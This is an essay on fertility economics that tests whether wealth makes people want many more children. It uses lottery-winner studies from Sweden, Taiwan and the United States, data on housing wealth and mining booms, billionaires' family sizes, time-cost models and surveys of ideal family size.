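For one value of the exponent, which both versions allow, only the total consumption of descendants matters, not their number. Ten descendants who consume 100 units each are then worth as much as a hundred who consume 10 each. A very rich founder with this preference would want a rich line of descendants but would not care how large it was. He could satisfy an endless concern for his descendants by leaving an enormous fortune to two children.

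The Barro–Becker model does not easily explain why richer people had fewer children. Richer parents give up more pay for each child, but if their children will also be well paid, the parents value each child's life more. In the version that Jones and colleagues examine, the two effects cancel and families at every level of pay have the same number of children.

### Other explanations of the decline

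In poor countries without pensions or safe ways to save, parents often relied on their children for support in old age. Goldin counts the growth of capital markets and social insurance among the reasons fertility fell. This explanation requires no change in the taste for children, but it affects what we can infer from the large families of the past. If parents had their fourth and fifth children partly as a pension, they may never have wanted that many for their own sake.

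The economist Richard Easterlin argued that couples compare their income with the standard of living they grew up to expect, and have more children when they can easily exceed it. Nakakuni, Tertilt and Yum (2026), in *Low Fertility Around the World*, trace research on such aspirations to his work of the 1960s and 1970s. If the woman in the first model regards half her full-time pay as already committed to a decent standard of living, she has one child instead of two. Her taste for children is unchanged, and a fortune would still lead her to have many more unless the standard of living she considers decent rose with it. Under Easterlin's theory, the effect of extreme wealth on fertility therefore depends on how fast people get used to being rich.

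Contraception can also lower fertility without changing tastes, but it is more direct evidence against the idea that people want ever more children. If couples have fewer births once they can control them, they did not want the extra births, given the money and time a child would take. Goldin notes that differences in access cannot explain why richer people had fewer children, because the pattern continued after modern methods spread.

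She thinks the contraceptive pill had its main effect indirectly. Once young single American women could get it, around 1970, they put off marriage and trained for professions. The share of women among law and medical students tripled between 1972 and 1982. The pill therefore raised the price of a child, because women had better-paid careers to interrupt. Some of the first women to delay may have misjudged how long they could wait, since 28 per cent of women graduates born in 1955 never had children, compared with 17.5 per cent of those born in 1974.

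Goldin gives most weight to women's greater freedom to choose, combined with doubts about whether fathers will share the work. In her model, every woman places the same value, *K*, on having a child. A woman with a career loses the extra pay it brings if she has a child with a man who turns out not to help. If *K* is 30 and the career pays 40 more than an ordinary job, she has a child only if more than 25 per cent of men are dependable. If the career pays 100 more, that threshold rises to 70 per cent. Births can therefore fall even if women value children as much as before.

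International differences fit this account fairly well. In 2019 women in Japan and Italy did about three hours more housework and caring a day than men, and fertility was about 1.3 in both countries. In Sweden and Denmark the gap was under an hour and fertility was 1.7. But Nordic fertility later fell, so more equal sharing at home was not enough to keep it near replacement level. Goldin's model also allows each woman only one child, so it provides no evidence on whether anyone would want ten.

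Social norms can affect either the price of a child or the taste for children. Nakakuni and colleagues describe norms about family size, paid childcare, gender roles, education and birth control. Disapproval of nurseries and pressure to pay for tutors both raise the price of a child. A two-child norm is harder to classify. Some couples may stop at two only because their friends do, while others who grew up with the norm may sincerely want two.

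Studies of immigrants' families suggest that people inherit ideas about family size. Among American women with foreign-born parents, those whose fathers came from countries with one more birth per woman had about 0.2 more children. A German study that allowed for lasting differences between countries of origin found an effect of 0.15. Within each study, the women lived in the same country and faced broadly similar prices, so the differences probably partly reflect norms or tastes, although the effects are small.

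Surveys also provide more direct evidence that tastes have recently changed. *Falling Fertility* (Fernández, Berniell and Onofri, 2026) compares surveys from rich countries taken about a decade apart. The share of people intending to have a child within three years fell from 28 to 21 per cent. The largest contributor to this fall was a decline in the belief that men or women need children to lead a fulfilled life. People also became more likely to see children as interfering with their parents' freedom. These are statistical associations, and some people may have changed their views after deciding against children for other reasons. But if attitudes changed first, the cost of children does not fully explain recent low fertility.

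Kearney and Levine call the broader change "shifting priorities" in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* (2026). Young adults have more ways to spend their time than their parents had, including travel, online entertainment and more absorbing careers. In a 2023 American poll, 71 per cent of adults said an enjoyable career was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, while 26 per cent said the same of having children.

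Competing uses of time can lower fertility even if people love children as much as ever, because each hour with a child now means giving up something better. This effect and a weaker taste for children look the same in the birth rate. Kearney and Levine seem to have both in mind, since they describe parenthood as having a higher opportunity cost and a lower priority. Rich people have no more hours in the day than anyone else, so greater wealth would do little to ease this shortage of time unless parents were willing to leave much of the raising to others.

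Kearney and Levine doubt that ordinary changes in prices and incomes can explain the decline, partly because parents respond weakly to cash. They cite a review of two dozen studies in which payments worth 10 per cent of a household's budget raised births by 0.5 to 4.1 per cent. In the logarithmic model, a permanent 10 per cent increase in lifetime resources would raise births by 10 per cent, so if the payments were permanent, the response was less than half what the model implies. If they lasted only a few years, they were small compared with the lifetime price of a child, and even parents who wanted many more children would have responded weakly. Women who had already settled on a career may also have had little room to change their plans.

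## What people do with unearned money

Unlike a pay rise, a lottery prize gives a parent more to spend without raising the pay she loses when she takes time off for a child. If winners then have many more children, lack of money was holding them back. If they don't, they either have about as many as they want or lack something that money can't easily buy.

Lottery prizes isolate the effect of extra money better than any other windfall economists have studied. Rising house prices and mining booms have made many families suddenly richer, but they can also change the cost of raising a child.

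### Lottery winners in three countries

*Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) followed about 77,000 Swedes aged 18 to 44 who took part in lotteries between 1986 and 2011. It compared people who had the same chance of a large prize but won different amounts. Much of the evidence comes from a scratch-card game whose winners drew their prizes on live television. A prize of a million kronor (about $140,000, or five to six years of a typical Swedish adult's disposable income) led to 2.9 extra children per hundred winners after five years and 3.3 after ten. The margin of error on the ten-year figure just includes zero.

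In *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025) used US tax records for 888,000 people aged 25 to 44 who won at least $1,000 in a lottery. They did not know who had bought which tickets, so they compared winners of large and small prizes, then checked the difference against people who won six or more years later. Five years after a win, the total number of births had hardly changed. The estimate rules out more than one extra child per hundred winners of $100,000.

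*The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility* (Tsai, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to about 407,000 lottery winners in Taiwan. One lottery there uses numbers printed on shop receipts, so shoppers enter automatically and the winners resemble the general population. A prize of NT$5 million, about $165,000, led to 0.063 extra children within six years.

Cesarini and colleagues put the three results on the same scale:

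| Country | Extra children per $100,000, after five years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.021 | 0.003 to 0.039 |
| Taiwan | 0.014 | 0.006 to 0.021 |
| United States | 0.001 | −0.009 to 0.010 |
| Weighted average | 0.010 | 0.004 to 0.015 |

On average, about $10 million in prizes produces one extra child within five years. The three countries differ by slightly more than chance would usually produce, and nobody has a convincing explanation. Tsai and colleagues think the gap is more likely to come from a weaker link between marriage and childbearing in the United States than from money mattering more where the state gives parents less help. American winners responded least, even though American parents get the least help of the three.

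In 1832 the state of Georgia gave away land in a lottery, and the average winner received a plot worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay. According to Cesarini and colleagues, Bleakley and Ferrie found that winners had 0.18 more children than losers, and that the effect lasted for the 18 years they could study.

### Earlier births and extra births

American lottery winners seem to have had children sooner without having more of them. Among childless people, $100,000 raised the chance of a birth in the following year by 0.9 percentage points, from about 4.5 per cent. Within five years the difference in total births had disappeared. Parents who had brought a birth forward were unusually likely to be neither working nor studying afterwards, so Bulman and colleagues think the money mainly let them stay at home with a young child.

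In Taiwan these look more like additional births than earlier ones. The effect was still there after eight years among winners whom the researchers could follow that long. People who were over 30 when they won also had more children, and by the end of the study they were 43 on average, an age when few further births were likely. The Swedish estimate does not shrink between the fifth year and the tenth, but it is too imprecise to show whether the births there were additional.

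### Men, women and marriage

Ten years after winning, Swedish men had 0.056 extra children per million kronor. The figure for women was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap was clearest among winners over 35, when women's fertility has fallen much further than men's, so it need not mean that men want more children. The data also can't rule out that men and women respond alike. American men and women showed no clear difference.

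Men who won money had more children partly because they became more likely to marry. Winning a million kronor raised a single Swedish man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, and a prize of NT$5 million had about the same effect on single men in Taiwan. Neither prize had a clear effect on single women's chances of marrying. The increase in marriage accounts for roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the extra children among Swedish male winners and 42 per cent among Taiwanese male winners. In the United States, prizes made both sexes more likely to marry, and more than half of the births that single, childless winners brought forward were accompanied by a new marriage.

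A man who wins a lottery becomes richer than his rivals, which may be why he finds a wife more easily. He would gain no such advantage if everyone became richer together. Cesarini and colleagues therefore say that their estimate is probably an upper bound on the effect of a general rise in wealth, which is the kind of rise that the argument from falling fertility is about. But the estimate would not be an upper bound if men need a certain level of financial security before they marry, because then a richer society would have more marriages.

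### Parents who already had children

Parents responded much less than childless people. In Taiwan, NT$5 million led to 0.102 extra children among the childless and 0.032 among parents. The effect was largest, at 0.178, for childless married couples, and was not significant for married couples who already had a child. In Sweden, the effect was largest among unmarried, childless winners. In the United States, there was clear evidence of earlier births only among the childless.

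Taiwanese couples who already had children hardly responded at all to unearned money. If they wanted ever more children, they should have wanted a third or fourth once they could afford it. The pattern fits better with people who want one or two children and use the money to have them. Age explains some of it, since parents tend to be older than the childless, but it's unlikely to explain why these parents responded so little.

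Taiwanese parents did spend money on the children they had. A prize of NT$5 million made them almost six percentage points more likely to buy a home in an area that sends many students to top universities. It also nearly doubled the share of winners' children who studied abroad, though that share was very low to begin with. In the schooling model described earlier, a windfall increases the number of children and leaves spending per child unchanged. These parents did something closer to the reverse, although a home in a good area also benefits the adults who live in it.

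### Rising house prices

When house prices rise, owners gain wealth, but a larger home for a growing family also becomes more expensive. Renters face the higher cost without the gain. Lovenheim and Mumford (2013), in *Do Family Wealth Shocks Affect Fertility Choices?*, used this difference to study American women aged 25 to 44 between 1985 and 2007. Among owners, a $100,000 rise in home value over four years increased the chance of a birth in a given year from 5 per cent to about 5.8 per cent. Renters in places where prices rose showed no clear change, which suggests that a strong local economy was not the cause.

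The size of the effect depends somewhat on the method. When Lovenheim and Mumford replaced each owner's reported gain with the average price growth in her city, the increase over four years was closer to 0.6 percentage points. Bulman and colleagues cite several other studies that found positive short-run effects, including a 2014 study by Dettling and Kearney that also compares owners with renters. They object that none of these studies directly measures how many children people end up with. But Lovenheim and Mumford found a response at every age from 25 to 45, and women in their forties have few later births to bring forward, so the increase probably doesn't come only from people having children earlier.

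Expensive housing may still lower fertility overall. The economist Benjamin Couillard estimates that rising housing costs since 1990 have led to 11 per cent fewer children in the United States, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Housing costs and fertility* (2025). His estimate depends on the model of family choice in which he varied housing costs. He also finds that building large homes would produce 2.3 times as many births as spending the same amount on small ones. This is a response to the price of raising a child, and it could occur under almost any preference for children that doesn't strictly cap their number.

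### Coal and fracking booms

Mining booms raise pay, mostly for men. Lovenheim and Mumford report that Black and co-authors found births rose after men's incomes did in the American coal boom of the 1970s. Kearney and Wilson found more births during the fracking boom, including births outside marriage.

These gains are earned, so they are not strictly windfalls. They are close to windfalls for a couple in which the wife does all the childcare, because the husband's higher pay doesn't make her time more expensive. But couples can also divide the work at home differently when his pay rises, and a boom in one region may not show how people elsewhere would behave. Like the housing studies, this research measures births over a few years, so it doesn't establish how much of the rise came from couples having children earlier rather than having more.

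### Payments for having children

Unlike a lottery prize, baby bonuses and child allowances go only to people who have children, so they lower the price of a child as well as raising income.

In the logarithmic model from the previous section, a woman with no unearned income has two children. An unconditional gift worth 1 per cent of her lifetime pay raises this to 2.02. If she instead receives the same sum for each child, the price of a child falls by a tenth and she has 2.22. A strong response to baby bonuses would therefore be weak evidence of what people would do if they simply became richer.

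Actual responses to financial incentives have varied. Lovenheim and Mumford summarise research in which births rose sharply after Quebec introduced a temporary subsidy, though later work suggests women may have had the same number of children sooner. Financial incentives had a strong effect on fertility among poorer families in Israel. In the United States, child tax benefits had a small positive long-run effect, mostly on the timing of births.

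Such payments are expensive for each extra birth because most of the money goes to parents who would have had the child anyway. The cost can be roughly estimated from the review that Kearney and Levine cite. At its upper figure, 4.1 per cent more births, a government pays 104.1 bonuses for every 4.1 extra births, or about 25 for each. At its lower figure, 0.5 per cent, it pays about 200 for each. If the bonus is a single payment of $6,000, a tenth of a $60,000 household budget, an extra birth costs between about $150,000 and $1.2 million, and more if some of the births would have happened later without the bonus. That is still far less than the $10 million per extra birth for lottery prizes, as one would expect if the price of a child affects births more than income does.

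### Comparison with an unsatiated taste

If people's taste for children is logarithmic, the number they have grows in proportion to their lifetime resources. The table compares this prediction with winners' actual fertility. It assumes that a couple pools two incomes for forty years and would have two children without the win. For Georgia it instead assumes 5.6 children, the average for American women born in the late 1820s. For Taiwan it assumes 1.3 children and a joint income of NT$1 million a year.

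| Windfall | Share of a couple's lifetime income | Extra children predicted | Extra children found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, plot of land | 6% | 0.35 | 0.18 after 18 years |
| Sweden, 1 million kronor | 7% | 0.14 | 0.03 after 10 years |
| United States, $100,000 | 5% | 0.09 | 0.001 after 5 years |
| Taiwan, NT$5 million | 13% | 0.16 | 0.06 after 6 years |
| Taiwan, over NT$50 million | over 125% | over 1.6 | 0.28 after 6 years |
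| United States, over $1 million | 109% at the median | 2.2 | 0.07 after 5 years |

The predictions are rough, and probably too high for the smaller prizes. The average winner was in their early or mid-thirties, and many winners had finished having children or had no partner. If only half of the winners could still have another child, the predictions would halve. The Taiwanese result for NT$5 million would then be close to what a logarithmic taste implies. The Swedish result would be about half of the halved prediction, and the American result would still be far below its own.

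House prices provide the best evidence for a taste that keeps growing with wealth. The American owners had family incomes of about $86,000 a year, so a gain of $100,000 was about 3 per cent of what they would earn over forty years. A logarithmic taste predicts about 0.06 extra children from such a gain. The rise in births that Lovenheim and Mumford found would produce that many if it lasted seven years and none of the births merely came early. They also report that a 10 per cent rise in housing wealth raises births by 1.3 per cent. A logarithmic taste would predict only about 0.2 per cent, because housing wealth was such a small part of these families' lifetime resources.

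The largest prizes are much harder to reconcile with an unsatiated taste for descendants. Half of the Americans who won over $1 million received at least $2.4 million after tax, enough to double the lifetime earnings of a typical couple among the winners. These wins raised the average number of children by an estimated 0.07, and the upper end of the 95 per cent range is about 0.15. If just one in ten of these winners had had two extra children, the average would have risen by 0.2. Even the bounded taste in the earlier example would lead a couple whose resources doubled to have one extra child. But there were only 815 of these winners, and five years is a short time in which to enlarge a family.

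### What a prize cannot buy

A prize leaves the winner's wage unchanged, but a very large one can still make her time more valuable to her. Someone with several million dollars may stop working, and each hour she spends with a child is then an hour she can't spend on other things, such as travel or rest. So big winners might have few extra children even if they would want many more in a world where raising them took less of their time.

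Partners and fertile years are also limited. A winner needs a partner who also wants another child, unless she is willing to have one alone. A woman who wins at 36 has only a few years to act on a new wish for a large family, and she may already have arranged her home and career around a small one. Winners also still live among people with one or two children, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what would happen if a whole society grew rich and its idea of a normal family changed.

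Even the biggest prizes are small compared with the wealth the argument concerns. American prizes over $1 million averaged about $6.8 million, enough to roughly quadruple a couple's lifetime resources, whereas the woman in the first example became a hundred times richer. The desire for children doesn't seem to grow strongly when lottery winners' resources double or quadruple, at least within a few years. But lottery studies can't show whether a small group with an unusually strong desire for descendants would have hundreds if they could afford to, because a few such people would hardly change the average and no prize studied so far is large enough for them to try.

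## How many children the rich have

Most lottery winners get their money in their thirties, and researchers follow them for only a few years afterwards. People with high incomes or large fortunes have much longer to act on a wish for a bigger family. In rich countries, they generally had fewer children than the poor for much of the twentieth century, and many people believe they still do. That is no longer true in Sweden, and in the United States it is now truer of women than of men.

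### Income and family size in Sweden and the United States

Kolk (2023), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, added up the incomes that Swedish-born people received between the ages of 20 and 60 and compared the totals with the number of children they had. A lifetime total is more useful here than one year's income, which can drop when a parent takes leave to care for a baby. Among men born between 1940 and 1970, Kolk found that the number of children rose all the way up the income scale, with the richest men having up to twice as many as the poorest.

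For Swedish women the pattern reversed within a generation. Among those born in the 1940s, women with little or no income had the most children, and many of them were housewives whose husbands earned well. Among those born in the 1960s and later, women with very low incomes had the fewest, and above a certain income there was little difference. But the date of the reversal depends on what counts as income. The main figures in Kolk's *Income and fertility* include parental leave pay and child allowances, which go mostly to mothers and so make women with children look richer. When Kolk counts only earnings from work, the link between women's income and number of children first turns positive among those born around 1970.

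Even the richest Swedes rarely have large families. Stockholm University's *Swedes with high incomes have more children* (2022) reports that they are more likely than others to have two, three or four children. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of Swedes have five or more, and these parents have somewhat lower incomes than parents of two to four. Money seems to help Swedes have families of ordinary size, but there is little sign that it leads them to have larger ones.

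In the United States, men with higher incomes still tend to have more children, while women with higher incomes tend to have fewer. In *Whose Money?*, Hopcroft found both patterns in a 2021 national survey with 56,725 cases. The survey measured income and family size at the same time, so part of the link may come from the effect of having children on parents' income. Mothers of several children often cut their working hours, and fathers may work more.

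The time-cost theory predicts these opposite signs for men and women in couples where the wife does most of the childcare. Hopcroft's earlier study, *Husband's income, wife's income, and number of biological children in the US* (2022), fits this prediction well, since men with higher incomes had more children and men whose wives had higher incomes had fewer.

Among married couples, the old negative link between income and fertility has largely gone. Bar, Hazan and colleagues (2018), in *Why did Rich Families Increase their Fertility?*, ranked white, non-Hispanic American couples by income. In 1980 richer couples clearly had fewer children. By 2010 fertility had hardly changed in the poorer half, but it had risen by 0.83 children in the richest tenth and by 0.64 in the next. Fertility in these two groups together rose by 40 per cent, which implies an increase from about 1.8 children to 2.6.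 These figures describe a hypothetical couple who keep the same income rank for life, and are not counts of completed families. Goldin's counts for highly educated women show no such rise.

| Group | How family size changes with income |
|---|---|
| Swedish men born 1940–70 | Rises throughout |
| Swedish women born in the 1940s | Falls |
| Swedish women born in the 1960s and later | Rises from the bottom, then levels off |
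| American men, 2021 | Rises |
| American women, 2021 | Falls |
| American married couples, 1980 | Falls |
| American married couples, 2010 | Flat, or slightly higher at both ends |

Bar and colleagues explain the American change without assuming that tastes changed. Between 1980 and 2010, the pay of babysitters and housekeepers hardly grew, household appliances became much cheaper, and high earners' pay rose fast. Hired help therefore became cheap relative to a well-paid mother's time. They fitted a model to the 1980 data and then gave it the wages and prices of 2010. It predicted a 43.5 per cent rise in fertility for the richest fifth, close to the 39.9 per cent in the data. The price of help affected fertility more than the extra income did.

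Other work by some of the same economists suggests a smaller effect. In *Marketization and the Fertility of Highly Educated Women*, Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi estimate that cheaper help explains only 11.9 per cent of the increase in the number of children living with highly educated women. So the price of care probably matters, but it is unclear how much.

In Bar and colleagues' model, parents' satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the number of children they have, so rich American couples behave roughly like people who always want more children but face a high price for them. Hired help can also replace a mother's time quite easily in the model, so families would grow without limit if incomes kept rising. The model already predicts about 0.4 more children than the richest tenth had in 2010.

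### Marriage and childlessness

A rich group can have more children on average than a poor one even if parents in both have equally large families, because more of the poor may be childless. Differences in childlessness explain much of the gap in Sweden. Kolk and Barclay (2020), in *Do income and marriage mediate the relationship between cognitive ability and fertility?*, studied Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, using records that cover almost all births. About 21 per cent of these men had no children by the age of 45. Men in the bottom three tenths of the income scale had far fewer children than those above them, and childlessness was far more common in the lowest tenth than in the top half.

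The men had about 1.8 children on average, so those who became fathers had about 2.3. If every rich man but only half of the poorest men became fathers, and fathers in both groups had 2.3 children, the rich would have twice as many children on average as the poor. A twofold difference between rich and poor men can therefore arise without anyone wanting an unusually large family.

The pattern is similar for education. *Evidence from Finland and Sweden*, a study of more than 2.5 million people born after 1956, reports that 37.4 per cent of Finnish men with the least schooling were childless, compared with 27.7 per cent of Finnish men overall.

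Much of this has to do with finding a partner. American men in the highest income group are about 57 percentage points more likely to marry than men in the lowest, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The Ideal Husband?* Some men without partners presumably wanted children, so their childlessness doesn't show what they wanted. Ill health can also reduce both a man's pay and his chance of having a family, in which case a higher income would not have done much to help him have one.

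Childlessness does not fully explain the links between income and number of children, since Hopcroft's study of husbands and wives found the same links among people who had at least one child. Some better-paid American fathers therefore have larger families than other fathers. But all these studies deal mainly with people for whom another child is still a serious expense.

### Billionaires' families

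A billionaire could pay for as many surrogates, nannies and schools as an ordinary person might imagine wanting. Most billionaires have also had plenty of time to have children, since their average age is 71 and only 9 per cent are under 50, according to Altrata's *Billionaire Census 2026* (2026).

The richest Americans have about three children each. Schnettler (2013), in *Revisiting a Sample of U.S. Billionaires*, studied whether the very rich have more sons. He and his assistants spent about two hours per person searching newspapers and websites for the children of the 400 richest Americans on the 2009 Forbes list. He counted 1,165 biological children of 364 parents, or 3.2 each. Twenty of the 400 were childless, and including them lowers the average to about 3.0. Reason's *Kids as Status Symbols and "Competitive Birthing"* gives a similar figure from 1997, 2.88 children per household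 on the Forbes list.

The worldwide list also has few very large families. *A Trivers-Willard Effect in Contemporary Humans* (Cameron and Dalerum, 2009) used the 1,046 billionaires on the 2008 Forbes list, which gave the number of children for 910 of them. Of these, 866 had at least one child. No woman had more than seven. One man had 61 children and another had 37, and everyone else had fewer than 20.

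These families are larger than average, but much smaller than an unsatiated taste would produce if money could buy everything a child needs. Suppose a child costs $2 million, enough for a surrogate, a full-time nanny for eighteen years and private schools. A person with $1 billion and one of the tastes from the first section would then have the following number of children:

| Taste for children | Children of a person with $1 billion |
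|---|---|
| Capped at two | 2 |
| Bounded (−1/*n*) | about 16 |
| Logarithmic | 100 |
| Linear | 492 |
| *Actual average, richest Americans in 2009* | *about 3* |

The result does not depend much on the exact price of a child. A billionaire with the logarithmic taste would stop at three children only if each cost about $67 million. If he had $10 billion, each would have to cost about $670 million.

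One way to reach such a price is to leave each child a large share of the fortune. A father who wants every child to be extremely rich gives up more for each one as he gets richer. This may well describe some billionaires. It resembles the version of the Barro–Becker model in which the number of descendants does not matter, so these billionaires would have no reason to use a larger fortune to have more children.

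Timing is another possible explanation. Many billionaires made their money late, when their wives could no longer have children. On the 2009 American list, 274 people were self-made and 126 were heirs, most of whom would have expected to be rich while they were young. Schnettler does not report family sizes for the two groups separately, so we can't tell from his study whether early wealth led to more children. Older billionaires could have had more children through surrogacy, but it was not available for much of their lives.

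The counts may also miss some children, because they come from press reports and public records, which would not usually include secret children or children from anonymous sperm donation. A few men with very large hidden families could noticeably raise the true average, but they would not change the typical number of children.

### Rulers, donors and men with dozens of children

Through most of history, men of higher status tended to have more children, according to The Japan Times (2024), and the link was probably strongest among despotic rulers. Genghis Khan supposedly fathered thousands, and a 2003 genetic study found that one in every 200 men alive, or about 20 million, may carry his Y chromosome. But the chromosome took roughly eight centuries to spread this widely, so its spread must have depended heavily on how many sons his descendants had.

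Such cases are weak evidence that rulers wanted descendants. Fath-Ali Shah of Persia had several hundred wives, and *The offspring sex ratio at birth*, a study of his harem, attributes their number to his desire for sexual variety. Without reliable contraception, a man with many sexual partners would have many children whether or not he wanted them. Rulers also used marriages and sons to hold power. Rich men today can have sex without having children and run a company without sons, and nearly all of them have small families.

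A few rich people have many children. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, was a "father of 13" according to a Fortune headline of February 2025. Two other men reportedly have more than a hundred offspring each, though one of these reports is disputed.

Pavel Durov, who founded the messaging service Telegram and is worth about $14.2 billion, has six children with three partners. *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that he has also donated sperm for fifteen years, and that the clinic told him this has led to more than 100 pregnancies. Durov says his will gives the resulting children the same rights as his other children. If there are 106 heirs and he leaves them everything, each will get about $134 million.

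Xu Bo, a Chinese video game entrepreneur with a fortune of about $1.1 billion, has used American surrogates. The Wall Street Journal found that he was seeking parental rights to at least four unborn children and had fathered, or was fathering, at least eight more. His company had reportedly said he had over 100 children through surrogates in the United States. The company has since accused the newspaper of making up information, and says only 12 of the alleged 100 or more were born in the United States. In CBS News' *U.S. surrogate for Chinese billionaire says she trusted agency to "protect surrogates"* (2026), the head of one American surrogacy agency says he did not know Xu was building such a large family.

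If the higher figure is right, Xu has about as many children as the logarithmic taste predicts for someone with his fortune. But he has reportedly aimed for specific numbers. He told a court in 2023 that he hoped for around 20 American-born children who could take over his business, and social media accounts linked to him mentioned 50 sons. A wish for 20 heirs can be satisfied, even though it is ten times what most people want. It also has a practical purpose, and someone who wants children to run a business might want fewer if machines could run it better.

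Durov's case is more useful as evidence about other men, because donating sperm takes only a few hours and someone else pays for the child and raises it. Men who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible would be eager to donate, even if they were poor. Clinics screen donors, and many countries limit how many families can use the same one, but most men have never tried to donate. Rich women could also have many genetic children by paying surrogates to carry their embryos, yet no woman on the 2008 list had more than seven children. These choices seem to me better evidence against a common desire for ever more descendants than the small families of people who raise their own children, because lack of money or time can't explain them.

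### How a few people could outweigh the rest

The average family size of billionaires may be a poor guide to the population that very rich people would create. Suppose 1,000 people each control enough resources to raise a million children. If 999 of them want two children each, they have 1,998 in total. If the last one has the linear taste described in the first section, that person has almost a million. The average is then about 1,000 children per person, although nobody has a family near that size, and one person has 99.8 per cent of the children.

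With a logarithmic taste, the exceptional person would have 200,000 children, which is still 99 per cent of the total. Population size depends almost entirely on the share of resources held by people with scale-seeking tastes, and very little on what the typical person wants.

Today's fortunes are too small for this to happen. On the 2008 list, the two men with the largest families had 98 children between them. If the other 864 parents averaged three, those two men had just under 4 per cent of all the children, which is a lot for two people out of 866 but far from a majority. Their share would grow if everyone became richer and only they kept having more children.

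This is a serious problem for the step from "most people do not want ever more descendants" to "the future population will be small". The first claim could be true of 99.9 per cent of people and the second could still be false, if the exceptions want descendants without limit, keep control of enough resources, and other people let them use the resources in this way. We can't tell from counts of billionaires' children whether any of them have no limit, because a man with 60 children might stop there or might want 6,000.

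### Attention that money cannot buy

The best defence of the view that people always want more descendants is that billionaires are less free to have children than they seem. Parents may want to know and love each child, and they can't hire someone else to do that for them.

Rodriguez and Wiblin discuss Wiblin's Twitter poll about a parent who hires a "supernanny" to play with their child. The nanny is better at it than the parent, and the child enjoys it more. About half the respondents thought this was good parenting and half thought it was bad. Wiblin suggests that the case separates two things people value: a happy child who learns a lot, and a close personal relationship between parent and child. Money can buy much of the first. The poll was informal and his followers are not typical of the public, but the distinction explains why nannies might not lead rich parents to have many more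 children.

A small change to the time-cost model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a parent has so much money that only time is scarce. Each child takes a share φ of that time, and no one else can provide it. If the parent values children and free time logarithmically, the best number of children makes

(1 − γ) · log(1 − φ*n*) + γ · log *n*

as large as possible, and the answer is *n* = γ/φ. With γ at 0.2 and φ at 0.1, as before, this is two children. It is two whether the parent has $10 million or $10 billion, because wealth does not appear in the formula. Even a parent with a linear taste would have fewer than ten. So if each child needs a fixed amount of a parent's own time, small families among billionaires are compatible with almost any taste for children.

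Some evidence suggests that rich parents treat time with children differently from other work at home. Bar and colleagues report that American women in the top three income deciles cut their work at home by more than 16 hours a week, while the time that top-income families spent directly with their children stayed about the same. These families seem to have bought help with cooking and cleaning more readily than help with childcare. But they were also having more children, so each child probably got less of their parents' undivided time. The later surveys also counted more activities as childcare, which may hide a fall in the time parents spent with their children. The amount of attention a child needs therefore seems somewhat flexible.

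Wiblin himself doubts that a close relationship requires so many hours. He points out that many adults love parents who never felt they had to play with them all weekend. If he is right, today's limit comes partly from a norm about good parenting, and parents could spend less time on each child if the norm changed.

Limits on a parent's attention explain why billionaires don't have hundreds of children better than they explain why billionaires stop at three. A father who can spare 40 hours a week and wants five hours a week alone with each child could manage eight, and he could have more once those eight had grown up. Billionaires can afford to work less, and many live for decades after their youngest child leaves home, yet few seem to have used this time to raise a second large family. Age, tiredness and a partner's wishes may be part of the reason, and three children may be enough for most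 of them.

If parents stop having children because they want a close relationship with each one, they want something more specific than descendants. Someone who only wanted descendants could leave the upbringing to others, as a sperm donor does. So this defence can be consistent with an unsatiated desire to raise children, but not with the claim that rich people commonly want as many descendants as they can get.

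People who never tired of raising children could still produce a large population if they had more time. Someone who stayed healthy and fertile for a thousand years and raised two children every twenty years would have a hundred, without ever caring for more than two at once. We can't tell from today's billionaires whether people would want that, because billionaires have only one ordinary lifetime.

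## How many children people say they want

People with small families might want more children if each one took less of their money and time, but birth records and the sizes of billionaires' families are not enough to tell whether they would. When asked directly in surveys, most people outside the poorest countries say they want two or three children, and few say more than four. It is less clear how much money and time they assume each child would take.

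### The numbers people name

Since 1936 the American polling company Gallup has asked people for "the ideal number of children for a family to have". In July 2025, according to Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children*, 6 per cent said one or none, 40 per cent two, 27 per cent three, 11 per cent four and 4 per cent five or more. The mean was 2.7, which implies that those who said five or more named roughly six to eight on average. If one respondent in a hundred had said 100, the mean would have been about one child higher, unless Gallup trims extreme answers.

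Europeans give slightly lower numbers. Sobotka and Beaujouan (2014), in *Two Is Best?*, collected 168 surveys of women of childbearing age in 37 European countries, taken between 1979 and 2012. Six in ten women gave two as the ideal number of children, and the mean was close to 2.2 in most countries. OECD's *Ideal and actual number of children* (2016) uses a 2011 survey of roughly 1,000 people in each of 27 countries, who were asked how many children would be ideal "for you personally". The average was just under 2.2 for men and about 2.3 for women.

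In poorer countries, the main source is the Demographic and Health Surveys, a long-running programme of household interviews. Interviewers ask a mother to imagine going back to before she had children and choosing "exactly the number of children to have in your whole life" (Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway 2025, *Unrealized fertility in demography*). Pritchett (1994), in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, gives average answers from this programme and an earlier one, such as 8 in Cameroon in 1978 and 3.1 in Sri Lanka in 1987.

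Many people in poor countries don't name a number. *Ideal family size decision and its associated factors* found that 47 per cent of women in southern Ethiopia gave no number. In Yemen, according to Pritchett, 30 per cent said the number was up to Allah. Some of these women may want as many children as possible, and others may think the number isn't theirs to choose. An average that leaves them out could miss some of the people most likely to want ever more children.

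The evidence for East Asia is narrower. *Fertility Intention and Related Factors for Having a Second or Third Child* covers 1,026 couples in Shanghai who already had one or two children. Their mean ideal number of children was 1.72, and only one couple named four or more. The law allowed most people in Shanghai only one child for decades, so these couples' answers may not be typical of the region.

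The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) has surveyed the widest range of countries at once. UNFPA's *State of World Population 2025* (2025) reports on 14,000 adults in 14 countries that hold 37 per cent of the world's people. The most common number wanted was two. Nigerian Tribune's *Nigeria's 4.3 fertility rate defies global trend* gives the shares from the same survey who wanted four or more:

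| People asked | Share naming four or more |
|---|---|
| Shanghai couples with one or two children | 0.1% |
| Women in 14 countries, 2025 | 9% |
| Men in 14 countries, 2025 | 11% |
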